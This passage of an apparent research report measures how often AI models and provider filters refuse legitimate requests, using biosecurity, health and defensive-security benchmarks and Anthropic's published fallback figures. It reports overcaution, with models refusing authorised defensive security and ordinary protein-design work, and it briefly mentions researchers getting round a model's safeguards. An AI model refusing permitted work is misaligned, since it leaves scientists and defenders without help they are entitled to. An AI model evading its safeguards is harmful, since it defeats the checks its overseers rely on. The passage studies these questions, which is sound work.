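| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |

On either definition, the refusal rate ranks the models wrongly. Kimi K2.6 refused the most but barely distinguished the benign prompts from the others. Grok 4.20 had the highest J but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, with no measured gain in safety because detection was already at 100%. On the leaderboard, the later Opus 4.8 refused 57% of benign prompts, though two of the three judges were different.

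The choice of definition reverses the verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused nearly all of the clearly dangerous prompts but few of the dual-use ones. RefusalBench favors the dual-use version because separating matched prompts is harder. However, the dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context, so refusing one may be a false positive. The should-refuse version is closer to this report's definition of detection, which counts only harmful requests, but it has just 15 prompts.

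A single J also does not account for partial compliance. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, which could range from a harmless pointer to a full procedure with a disclaimer. RefusalBench did not measure how much help these answers contained.

### Why the access path matters

Users reach a commercial model through an access path that includes both the model and the provider's filters. RefusalBench attributes most of the Anthropic refusals to this path as a whole. After adjusting for task type and risk level, it found that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The uncertainty range was wide, from 5.7 to 77.6, when the analysis accounted for similarity among replies from the same model.

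RefusalBench also reports that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals had the same recorded reason, "safety policy". The scoring rules assigned that reason automatically whenever a content filter had blocked the reply, which makes the uniformity weaker evidence. In a more informative second experiment, five models received 36 of the prompts with four different sets of standing instructions. The refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro rose from zero to 86.7% when the instructions told it to refuse if in doubt. The rates for the two Claude models tested changed by less than 7 percentage points, and both models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt whatever the instructions. A filter outside the model would produce this pattern, although firm training could too.

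In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. They used each provider's standard block message to distinguish filter blocks from the model's own refusals. GPT-5.5's provider filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Retraining the model to refuse less would therefore have recovered very little of the lost work.

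Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, which gives a negative J. One routine task asked for peptides that would bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research, and the word "toxin" could set off a filter. A hazardous task asked for help producing a protein without naming it, and only the attached sequence file revealed that it was a toxin. The designers had hidden the hazards to defeat filters that read only the text, so openly harmful requests might not produce negative scores.

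As with coding agents, the risk of a wrong block grows with the number of steps, and a single block can stop the whole analysis.

### A biology test with few false refusals

Not every expert test finds heavy losses. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Models should refuse 398 of them when members of the public ask, and answer the other 144. Of the 52 models tested, many answered all 144, and the lowest-scoring model answered 75% of them.

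The contrast with RefusalBench probably comes partly from the tasks. RefusalBench uses protein-design tasks, and Anthropic's refusal rate on benign targets ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the kind of design work. A model can answer nearly all of one biologist's questions about a subject and still refuse to carry out a task for another biologist.

SecureBio found that the models with the strongest safeguards tended to refuse permitted prompts more often, but that the trade-off was limited. During three months of testing, new provider-level blocks raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of high-risk prompts by almost 30% without reducing its answers to permitted ones. The accompanying paper, *BioTIER* (2026), concludes that stricter treatment of high-risk topics need not increase over-refusal. A published refusal rate can also become out of date within months, even when the model keeps its name.

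On this benchmark, a reply counts as a refusal if it offers only general background or safer alternatives instead of the requested information, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes a new model's results. FalseReject's useful safety rate would count many such replies as successes.

### How counting refusals changes measured accuracy

Scientists may also want a model to check for hazards, and its refusals then affect its measured accuracy. In *BioFirewall*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked three Claude models to screen 844 protein sequences, 482 of them stand-ins for dangerous toxins and 362 harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess 368 of the stand-ins and 24 of the harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 399 and 136, respectively.

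The researchers calculated accuracy in two ways. They first left out every sequence that the model had declined to assess, then counted each refusal as a warning of danger:

| Model | Treatment of refusals | Detection rate | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Left out | 28.1% | 1.5% | 0.27 |
| Opus 4.8 | Counted as warnings | 83.0% | 8.0% | 0.75 |
| Sonnet 5 | Left out | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.02 |
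| Sonnet 5 | Counted as warnings | 83.2% | 37.6% | 0.46 |

If refusals are excluded, Sonnet 5 appears to make no errors on harmless sequences. But it gave no verdict on 136 of them, so a laboratory would have received an answer for only 62%. Counting refusals as warnings accounts for these missing answers, but it also credits the model with detecting toxins it may never have examined. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues point out that a refusal is a response to policy and does not prove that the model identified the hazard. A model that never refuses can also be inaccurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 assessed every sequence and allowed all 482 toxins.

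LatchBio, a biotechnology software company, leaves refusals out of the pass rate on one of its biology benchmarks because a model can show its ability only on questions it attempts. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but researchers measuring usefulness have to count an unanswered legitimate request as a loss.

*BioFirewall* also reports that its own rule-based screening system refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. If those plans were independent, the true refusal rate would probably be below about 1%. But 280 of them were the same plan with a different gene name, and all 288 came from three templates. If they count as only three independent cases, the upper limit rises to 63%.

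RefusalBench has a similar problem because it includes only 15 prompts that models should refuse, each tested five times per model. When a model refused all 75 attempts, the paper put its true detection rate at 95% or higher. Treating the prompts rather than the attempts as independent cases reduces that lower bound to about 80%.

### Health questions

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied OR-Bench's method to health in *Health-ORSC-Bench*. They rewrote 2,306 harmful prompts into 31,920 prompts that at least four of seven safety classifiers labeled harmless.

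The hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least 10 of the 30 tested models had refused. Refusal rates on it are high by construction, but the differences between topics are still informative:

| Model | Biological or chemical harm | Self-harm | Medical misinformation | Mental abuse | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 77.5% | 68.3% | 61.4% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.7% | 39.4% | 61.7% | 61.8% | 46.9% |
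| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.4% | 63.4% | 22.2% | 22.9% | 41.4% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 have similar average refusal rates but refuse different users. A toxicologist would be refused far more often by Haiku, and someone writing about false medical claims would be refused more often by Gemini. Qwen-Max answered almost everything, which would be a good result only if it also refused harmful requests.

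A confident but wrong medical reply could injure someone. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model answers and also whether its reply is a safe completion, one that acknowledges the risks and gives substantive, accurate information. However, the benchmark's prompts are rewritten harmful requests rather than a sample of what doctors and patients ask.

A test with more ordinary instructions found lower rates. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a robot that assists patients. The models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and 44 of them refused fewer than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Unlike in OR-Bench, models that obeyed fewer harmful instructions did not generally refuse more harmless ones (the rank correlation between the two error rates was −0.10), so greater safety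 does not always come with more over-refusal.

### Defensive security work

Security engineers have to discuss attacks to stop them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were part of authorised defensive work, unlike prompts that researchers invent and label harmless.

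Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The average concealed much larger differences between tasks:

| Defensive task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

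A team that mainly read logs would have noticed no problem, while one trying to secure its servers would have had more than four in ten requests refused. The researchers identified refusals by matching phrases, and they included advice to consult a professional and vague answers without practical detail, so the rates cover more kinds of lost help than outright refusals.

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. But these words and any mention of authorisation predicted individual refusals poorly, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor based on a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. The models therefore seemed to react to a request's overall resemblance to an attack, and a defender could not reliably avoid refusals by changing a single word.

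Stating that the work was authorised did not help. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the defending team, the competition or similar context, and 11.6% of those that did not. Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when asking for something sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues reworded refused prompts to remove such mentions, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance if they reran only the refused prompts, since a model may answer on a second attempt anyway.

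The standing-instructions experiment in RefusalBench had a similar result. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher, its refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 41.7% to 61.7%. This is weak evidence that such a statement backfires, because the test used only 12 benign prompts and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Neither study gives reason to expect that an unverified statement will restore access. Because attackers can make the same claim, some providers offer separate access to professionals whose identity they have checked.

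All three models in the competition study are old, but the GlobeBench results described earlier suggest that the problem has not disappeared.

### When an expert's request deserves caution

Some of these refusals may be justified. Wintermute and colleagues say that their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that developers may reasonably set different limits. They argue that the tasks are legitimate because each resembles published research, so a filter that refuses them is stricter than the journals that printed the methods. But an AI agent may adapt a method to a user's own materials and correct the user's mistakes, which a journal article does not do. So although publication is good evidence that the work is legitimate, it is weaker evidence that helping with it is safe.

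SecureBio found that when models refused permitted prompts, those prompts were mostly close to dangerous topics. Its benchmark also includes 149 dual-use prompts that a model should refuse for the public but answer for verified researchers. Whether a model should answer the pyrogen question also depends on who is asking.

This objection matters less when the refusal rate is high. Suppose 15 of the 61 routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal deserved a refusal. A system that refused 74% of the set, or about 45 tasks, would still have wrongly refused at least 30 of the remaining 46, or 65%. A system that refused 7%, or about four tasks, might not have wrongly refused any. Disputed labels can therefore change the ranking of cautious but selective models, but they cannot explain the highest refusal rates.

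Refusing the benign prompts in RefusalBench is harder to defend, since they concern harmless targets and established methods. A developer could reply that instructions for redesigning a human protein might also work on a toxin. If so, a harmless target would not make the answer safe, and the filter would have to restrict the technique itself. Anthropic's refusals are partly consistent with such a policy, because they became more frequent the more directly someone could apply the result. The policy would protect against misuse by stopping nearly all enzyme designers, whose work is overwhelmingly legitimate.

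Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging a request by what the answer would contain, without relying on the user's stated purpose. Their criteria are how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how serious that attack could be, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. By these criteria, a request to analyse working malware may deserve some caution, because the answer could help someone reuse the malware. Advice on securing a server usually helps the defender far more than the attacker, yet the models in the competition study refused this kind of help most often.

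## Refusal and fallback rates on real traffic

A test of protein-design prompts can show that a filter stops most enzyme designers, but not how many enzyme designers use the assistant. Researchers need records of real use to find that out, and usually only the company running the assistant has them. Companies have published some figures from these records, but similar-looking figures can measure different things.

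### Ways to measure a live filter

A company can test a new filter on real traffic by running it silently, which engineers call a shadow deployment. The filter records what it would have blocked, while users get their answers as usual. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers this way for a month. Because the assistant still answers, a reviewer can see what the user would have lost. But a silent run misses how users react to being blocked, such as by rephrasing the question or giving up. It also lets harmful requests through unless another filter is already stopping them, so it suits a replacement filter better than the first filter on a dangerous new model.

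After launch, the company can count flags, but it must first decide what counts as a flag. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a lightweight first check sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Counting first-stage flags as refusals would have overstated the refusal rate by a factor of about 110. OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the first stage only determines whether the content is about biology.

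To separate right flags from wrong ones, someone has to read a sample of the flagged conversations. If the filter flags a share $r$ of all requests, a share $q$ of the sampled flags turn out to be legitimate, and $\pi$ is again the base rate of harmful requests, the false positive rate is:

$$f = \frac{rq}{1-\pi} \approx rq$$

Suppose a filter flags 500 of a million requests, and reviewers read 100 of the flagged requests and judge 80 legitimate. The filter therefore stopped about 400 legitimate requests, a false positive rate of 0.04%. With a sample this small, the true number could easily be from 360 to 440.

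Missed harmful requests are much harder to find. The filter in the first section's example let through almost a million requests, of which 5 were harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 of them to find one. Live records are therefore much better for measuring how much usefulness a filter removes than how much harm it prevents.

Reviewers can read only the traffic that the company has kept. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began to require that all traffic on models of that class, including business traffic, be stored for 30 days, partly to help find false positives. It has since announced a system that keeps enterprise customers' data in cloud storage they control, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. This is better for their privacy, but Anthropic may then depend on them to report wrong flags.

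Complaints can reveal errors that nobody thought to sample for. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) describes users' reports that harmless requests triggered the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists safeguards among the customer feedback topics that the new version addresses. But complaints can't be used to calculate an error rate, because most people who are wrongly blocked never report it and those who do may not be typical.

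### Anthropic's 0.38% and 0.05%

Anthropic's best-known production figures are 0.38% for its 2025 classifiers and 0.05% for the 2026 version. They suggest that refusals fell almost eightfold, but they measure different things:

| | 2025 classifiers | 2026 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| What it counts | Refusals added to the model's own | All queries the classifiers flagged |
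| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Traffic | 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai's Free and Pro users | Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic, December 2025 |
| Restricted subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

The 2025 figure of 0.38% is the increase in refusal rate that Sharma and colleagues found when they compared the guarded model with the same model without classifiers, so it is close to the usefulness lost to the filter itself. It amounts to only 19 conversations out of 5,000, and with sampling error the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

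The 2026 figure is a total that includes correct flags and may include queries that the model would have refused without a classifier. It is therefore an upper limit on both the false positive rate and the refusals that the filter adds.

The difference in units also affects the comparison. If a conversation contains five queries and flags are independent, flagging 0.05% of queries affects about 0.25% of conversations. The reduction from 0.38% would then be a factor of about 1.5 instead of almost 8.

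Cunningham and colleagues also made a better comparison by building their own version of the older system. It refused 0.073% of production traffic, compared with 0.05% for the new system, a reduction of about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system needed much less compute than either, and testers found fewer serious weaknesses in it per attempt, though they found only one to five in each of the three designs.

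Widening the restricted subject can greatly raise the refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues used the same improved training method for a classifier covering all four kinds of weapon, and it refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, more than four times the increase from the chemical-weapons classifier. Their earlier prototype, tuned primarily to resist attacks, refused about 44%. In automated tests on a sample of the earlier attacks, fewer succeeded against the newer classifier than against the prototype. Most of the prototype's refusals therefore seem to have added no protection, although no human attacker had targeted the newer classifier.

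### Claude Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Anthropic changed the filters for Claude Fable 5 and its successors several times and described the effect of each change, so the record for these models is more detailed than these single figures.

| Date | Change | Reported effect | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | All fallbacks, right or wrong |
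| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | More flags on routine coding | Benign requests; no figure given |
| August | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity false positives |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer | All blocks in early testing |

Anthropic gave the 5% figure on launch day and attributed the matching claim, that over 95% of sessions had no fallback, to "early data", so the data must have come mostly or entirely from before the model's public release. The figure also includes correct blocks (The Hacker News, 2026), so it is an upper bound on the share of sessions that the filter wrongly disrupted.

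That filter was in public use for only three days. After Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, the US government placed export controls on it on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model came back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The added protection was probably small, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

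Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin makes the classifier intervene early in case it misclassifies a request.

#### The cut in biology fallbacks

In August, Anthropic changed which biology requests its classifier flags. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained it on new examples. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could expect far more answers about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and health professionals could expect more help with clinical tasks.

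The cut also gives a rough estimate of how many of the launch filter's biology fallbacks were false positives. If the new classifier still catches everything the old one was right to catch, the share was at least 85%, even by Anthropic's own rules, which count blocks on professional virology and toxicology as correct. The true share could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. It could also be higher, because some of the remaining fallbacks are false positives.

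How much difference this made to a product depends on what its customers ask about. If biology accounts for a share $b$ of a product's fallbacks, and the 85% cut applies equally to every product, then:

$$\text{total reduction} = 0.85\,b$$

If biology fallbacks fell by 85% and other fallbacks stayed the same, total fallbacks would fall by 68% on a chat app where biology had caused 80% of them. They would fall by only 8.5% on a programming service where biology had caused 10%, and its users might not notice. Dividing the drop in total fallbacks by 0.85 gives biology's earlier share, so if a company reports a 34% drop on one product, biology had caused 40% of that product's fallbacks.

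#### The cuts in cybersecurity blocks

Fable 5.1 followed in September. MacRumors (2026) reports that Claude Code users should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that part of the cut came from allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Anthropic had therefore changed its rules as well as making the classifier more accurate.

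This makes the term "false positive" harder to interpret. Under the June rules, blocking a request to find vulnerabilities was correct, so allowing such requests reduces false positives only if the old blocks are judged by the new rules. Either way, the usefulness cost fell, because defenders could now get help with this work.

It is also unclear what baseline the 60% reduction is measured from. If the July classifier had raised false positives from 100 at launch to 150, a 60% cut would leave 60, which is only 40% below the launch level. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 confirms that it has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It adds that the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the more capable one.

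Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the latest version, Fable 5.2, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% in early testing on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

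These three percentages allow a rough estimate of what the filter had been blocking. If all of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned either cybersecurity or biology, and $c$ is the share that concerned cybersecurity, then:

$$0.60\,c + 0.40\,(1-c) = 0.55 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = 0.75$$

About three-quarters of the blocks would have concerned cybersecurity and a quarter biology. But if another 5% of blocks concerned something else and did not change, cybersecurity's share would rise to 85% and biology's would fall to 10%. Either way, cybersecurity was probably the main source of blocks by the autumn.

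Most combinations of these figures are invalid. The first 60% cut in cybersecurity blocks applies to false positives and the second to all blocks, so together they don't show that 16% of the original blocks remain. The launch figure is the only one in the record that gives a level rather than a change, and it counts sessions, so the later percentages can't be applied to it to get a current fallback rate.

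### The loss behind each fallback

These figures don't measure how much worse the fallback model's answers were. By August, the newer Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology, so biologists lost less per fallback than in June, and the number of fallbacks also fell. According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 still falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests, so the gap between the two models' answers may have grown for security engineers as Fable improved.

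Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights and fewer restrictions, gives one estimate of the combined effect. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. According to paddo, Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, but paddo thinks the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

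A few large losses or many small ones could produce this gap. If the safeguards reduced the success rate on affected tasks by 25 percentage points, they must have affected about a fifth of all tasks. If every affected task failed, they must have affected only about one task in twenty. A benchmark of difficult programming tasks doesn't represent ordinary traffic, but it measures lost work, which a fallback count leaves out.

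*Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 as a separate event, not in the answer. Outside evaluators who repeat this comparison need to check the logs for these events, because if they read only the answers, they would credit Fable with Opus's work.

### Requests, sessions, users and organisations

Anthropic's launch figure is a share of sessions, and a session can be one question or a job that runs all night. The blogger cozypet, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that the figure therefore hides the risk to long-running agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which could set off the classifier. If each request or call has the same independent probability $p$ of triggering the filter, the probability that a session of $n$ requests triggers it at least once is:

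$$s = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, the filter interrupts 1% of ten-question chats but 39% of agent runs with 500 calls. If 90% of sessions are such chats and 10% are such agent runs, the filter interrupts 4.8% of sessions overall. A company could then truthfully report that its filter triggers in under 5% of sessions, even though it interrupts 39% of the long agent runs. These figures assume that flags are independent. In practice, flags cluster in projects that touch on security or biology, so the filter will interrupt some agents repeatedly and others never.

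The same events look different again when the company counts people. Imagine a service with 1,000 users, divided equally among 50 organisations. In a week, each user has 20 sessions of ten requests, and the filter flags 600 requests in all:

| Counted by | Affected | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 600 | 200,000 | 0.3% |
| Sessions | 400 | 20,000 | 2% |
| Users | 80 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Organisations | 20 | 50 | 40% |

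All four rates are correct. The request rate is useful for estimating the total loss of usefulness, but an organisation deciding whether to buy the service may care more that two in five customers had a problem. The 80 affected users had 1,600 sessions in total, so the filter interrupted a quarter of their sessions, a figure that can't be read from any of the four rates.

Because a rerouted conversation stays on the weaker model, one flag can also affect several answers. If the weaker model writes an average of five answers in each affected session, it writes 2,000 answers, or 1% of the total. This is more than three times the share of requests that the filter flagged.

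Companies' rates are also hard to compare because their denominators differ. In OpenAI's sample, the automatic reviewer for Codex denied 0.07% of all actions. Comparing that with Anthropic's 5% of sessions requires knowing how many actions a session contains. If each session had 100 independent actions, a 0.07% denial rate would mean a denial in almost 7% of sessions. With ten actions, it would mean 0.7%. The two figures also measure different losses, since OpenAI's covers denied actions and Anthropic's covers rerouted answers.

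Comparisons between time periods can also mislead. The number of blocks can fall because fewer people used the product that month, and the block rate can fall because a new feature brought in users who never ask about restricted subjects. To isolate the effect of a change to the filter, a company can run the old and new versions silently on the same traffic.

### What the records miss

A log records what the user typed but not why. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so a reviewer may mark a disguised attack as a false positive. Harmless requests can also be counted as harmful. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to report ways around its filters. Their test requests look like attacks and should be blocked, but they would add to the filter's count of harmful requests even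 though the researchers meant no harm.

Logs also omit anything the company has not defined as an event. Answers weakened by Fable 5's hidden safeguard did not count as fallbacks until June, when Anthropic began to reroute those requests visibly, according to Willison. This change would increase the recorded number of fallbacks even if the filter flagged the same requests as before.

When a task stops after a block, the record rarely shows what the user lost. Someone who leaves after a rerouted answer may have got what they needed or given up. A block in the sixth hour of an eight-hour job counts as one flag, the same as a block on the first line of a chat. To tell these cases apart, a company would have to record how much work the agent had already done and whether the user retried, finished the job another way or abandoned it.

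The hardest losses to count are the questions users have stopped asking. Suppose biologists send 1,000 questions a week and the filter reroutes 900 of them. If half of the biologists give up and switch to another product, the filter will reroute 450 of the remaining 500. The number of fallbacks will halve and the fallback rate for the whole service will fall, even though the filter is no better and half of the biologists now get nothing from the assistant.

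Conversely, the number of rerouted questions can rise after a filter improves. If a new version reroutes only 15% of biology questions, but its reputation raises the number of questions to 4,000 a week, it will reroute 600. That is more than the 450 recorded while half of the biologists were away, even though far more biologists are now getting answers. A company can partly correct for this by tracking how many questions arrive on each subject as well as how many its filter reroutes. A rise in biology questions after a change like the one in August would suggest that people had been holding back, although publicity about the change could also attract users who had never tried to ask.

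## How users react to being refused

Researchers have tried to measure how much usefulness users lose when an assistant refuses a request by asking people to rate refusals, counting votes between competing answers, and tracking what users type next. None of these methods measures this loss directly, because a refusal can annoy users without depriving them of much help.

### An experiment with five styles of reply

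Zheng, Hu and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment, reported in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025). They asked 480 people in the US to try four chatbots, one each for dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Each person made two requests to each chatbot, which produced 3,840 rated replies. The requests were neutrally worded, and the researchers supplied a motive for each. For example, someone who asked how to light a fire without matches played either a camper preparing for a trip or a criminal who might need to destroy evidence. With each chatbot, everyone played a harmless role for one request and a malicious role for the other.

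GPT-4o had written the replies in advance in five styles. A direct refusal said something like "I can't answer that." An explained refusal added a reason, and a redirection offered related information instead. A full answer gave everything the user had asked for. Partial compliance stayed on the topic but was deliberately vague, with no usable detail and no sign that anything was missing. In OpenAI's version of partial compliance, the information it does give is meant to be useful.

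For some participants, the chatbots answered the harmless requests in full and refused the malicious ones. For the rest, they did the reverse. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale, calculated from the published regression results.

| Style of reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.38 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.96 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
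| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 2.59 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 1.70 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

People preferred full answers, but partial compliance reduced satisfaction by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. The style of the reply explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the motive explained 0.04%. The best predictor of satisfaction was whether the reply matched the person's expectations. However, participants rated both on the same questionnaire, so anyone who liked a reply would probably have rated it highly on both.

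Zheng and colleagues then classified replies from nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the models rarely used partial compliance. They also tested six models that score answers, five of them reward models of the kind developers use in training. These six often ranked partial compliance lowest of the refusal styles, and several ranked direct refusals highest when the motive was malicious. Training on such scores would steer a model away from partial compliance, the refusal style that people disliked least.

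The experiment has several limits. Participants saw a single ready-made reply and couldn't ask a follow-up question. They all lived in the US, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in role. The requests included an explanation of how vaccines work and some classic jokes, which almost anyone would expect an assistant to provide. People may be more tolerant of refusals when the request is plainly dangerous.

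### Votes against refusals

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, all from conversations in which the user sent only one prompt. A classifier with 88% accuracy on a test set separated ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or propriety, from technical ones, which cite limits such as having no access to current prices. It also identified disclaimers, in which the model states a reservation but still attempts the task.

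| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave a normal answer, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%. After adjusting for the models involved and features such as answer length, Pasch found that a technical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 21 percentage points and an ethical one by 37. Disclaimers lowered it much less. Ethical disclaimers had a slightly higher overall win rate than normal answers, partly because some of their opponents had refused. Against normal answers, they won 27% of the time.

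Users may dislike ethical refusals more than technical ones because they feel judged, as Pasch suggests. But the two kinds of refusal also respond to different questions, which could explain the difference. If one model declines to give today's gold price and the other invents one, some voters will notice and prefer the refusal. The votes don't record people's reasons, so they don't show which explanation is right.

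About 70% of the ethical refusals concerned prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Voters preferred these refusals 7% of the time. Refusals of flagged prompts were more likely to be justified, but voters preferred them only slightly more often, 11% of the time.

Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a 9-point higher chance of winning, but this may be because longer refusals offered more help. People who visit a site to compare models may also be less patient with refusals than people with work to do.

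Developers who use language models as judges may miss users' dislike of refusals. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that these judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, but found no such gap for technical refusals.

### What people do next

Leaving a conversation has more consequences for the user and the company than a one-click vote. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public logs of conversations with 15 models to estimate how often refusals make people leave. Simply comparing how often people leave after refusals and after answers would be misleading, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue even when they get an answer.

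Kireyev's method relies on the randomness in models' replies, which can lead the same model to refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In one example, ten people or sessions sent GPT-4 Turbo the same request for a cartoon plot, and it refused nine times and answered once. The method compares conversations with similar wording and similar moderation scores to estimate

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y_{\text{refused}} - Y_{\text{answered}} \mid \text{the model refused}\,]$$

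where $Y$ is 1 if the user sends another message and 0 otherwise. For the open model Koala, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjusted difference was only 3 points and could have been chance.

Kireyev obtained precise enough estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Two later versions of GPT-4 had drops of 13.4 and 9.8 points, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so this does not prove that users became more tolerant. The effect also varied by user group. For the same version of GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts.

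People who stayed in the conversation after a refusal were often still trying to get the original answer. Of those who sent another message, 58% repeated or reworded the request and another 20% tried to get around the refusal. A company that treated every further message as engagement would count these attempts as successes.

It is also hard to tell why users leave a conversation. Even when GPT-4 Turbo answered, only about 36–41% of users in the risky sample sent another message, presumably because many had what they needed. Users who open a new chat to ask the same question also count as having left. The logs cover 2023 to mid-2025 and come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts, so the figures may not apply to current commercial assistants.

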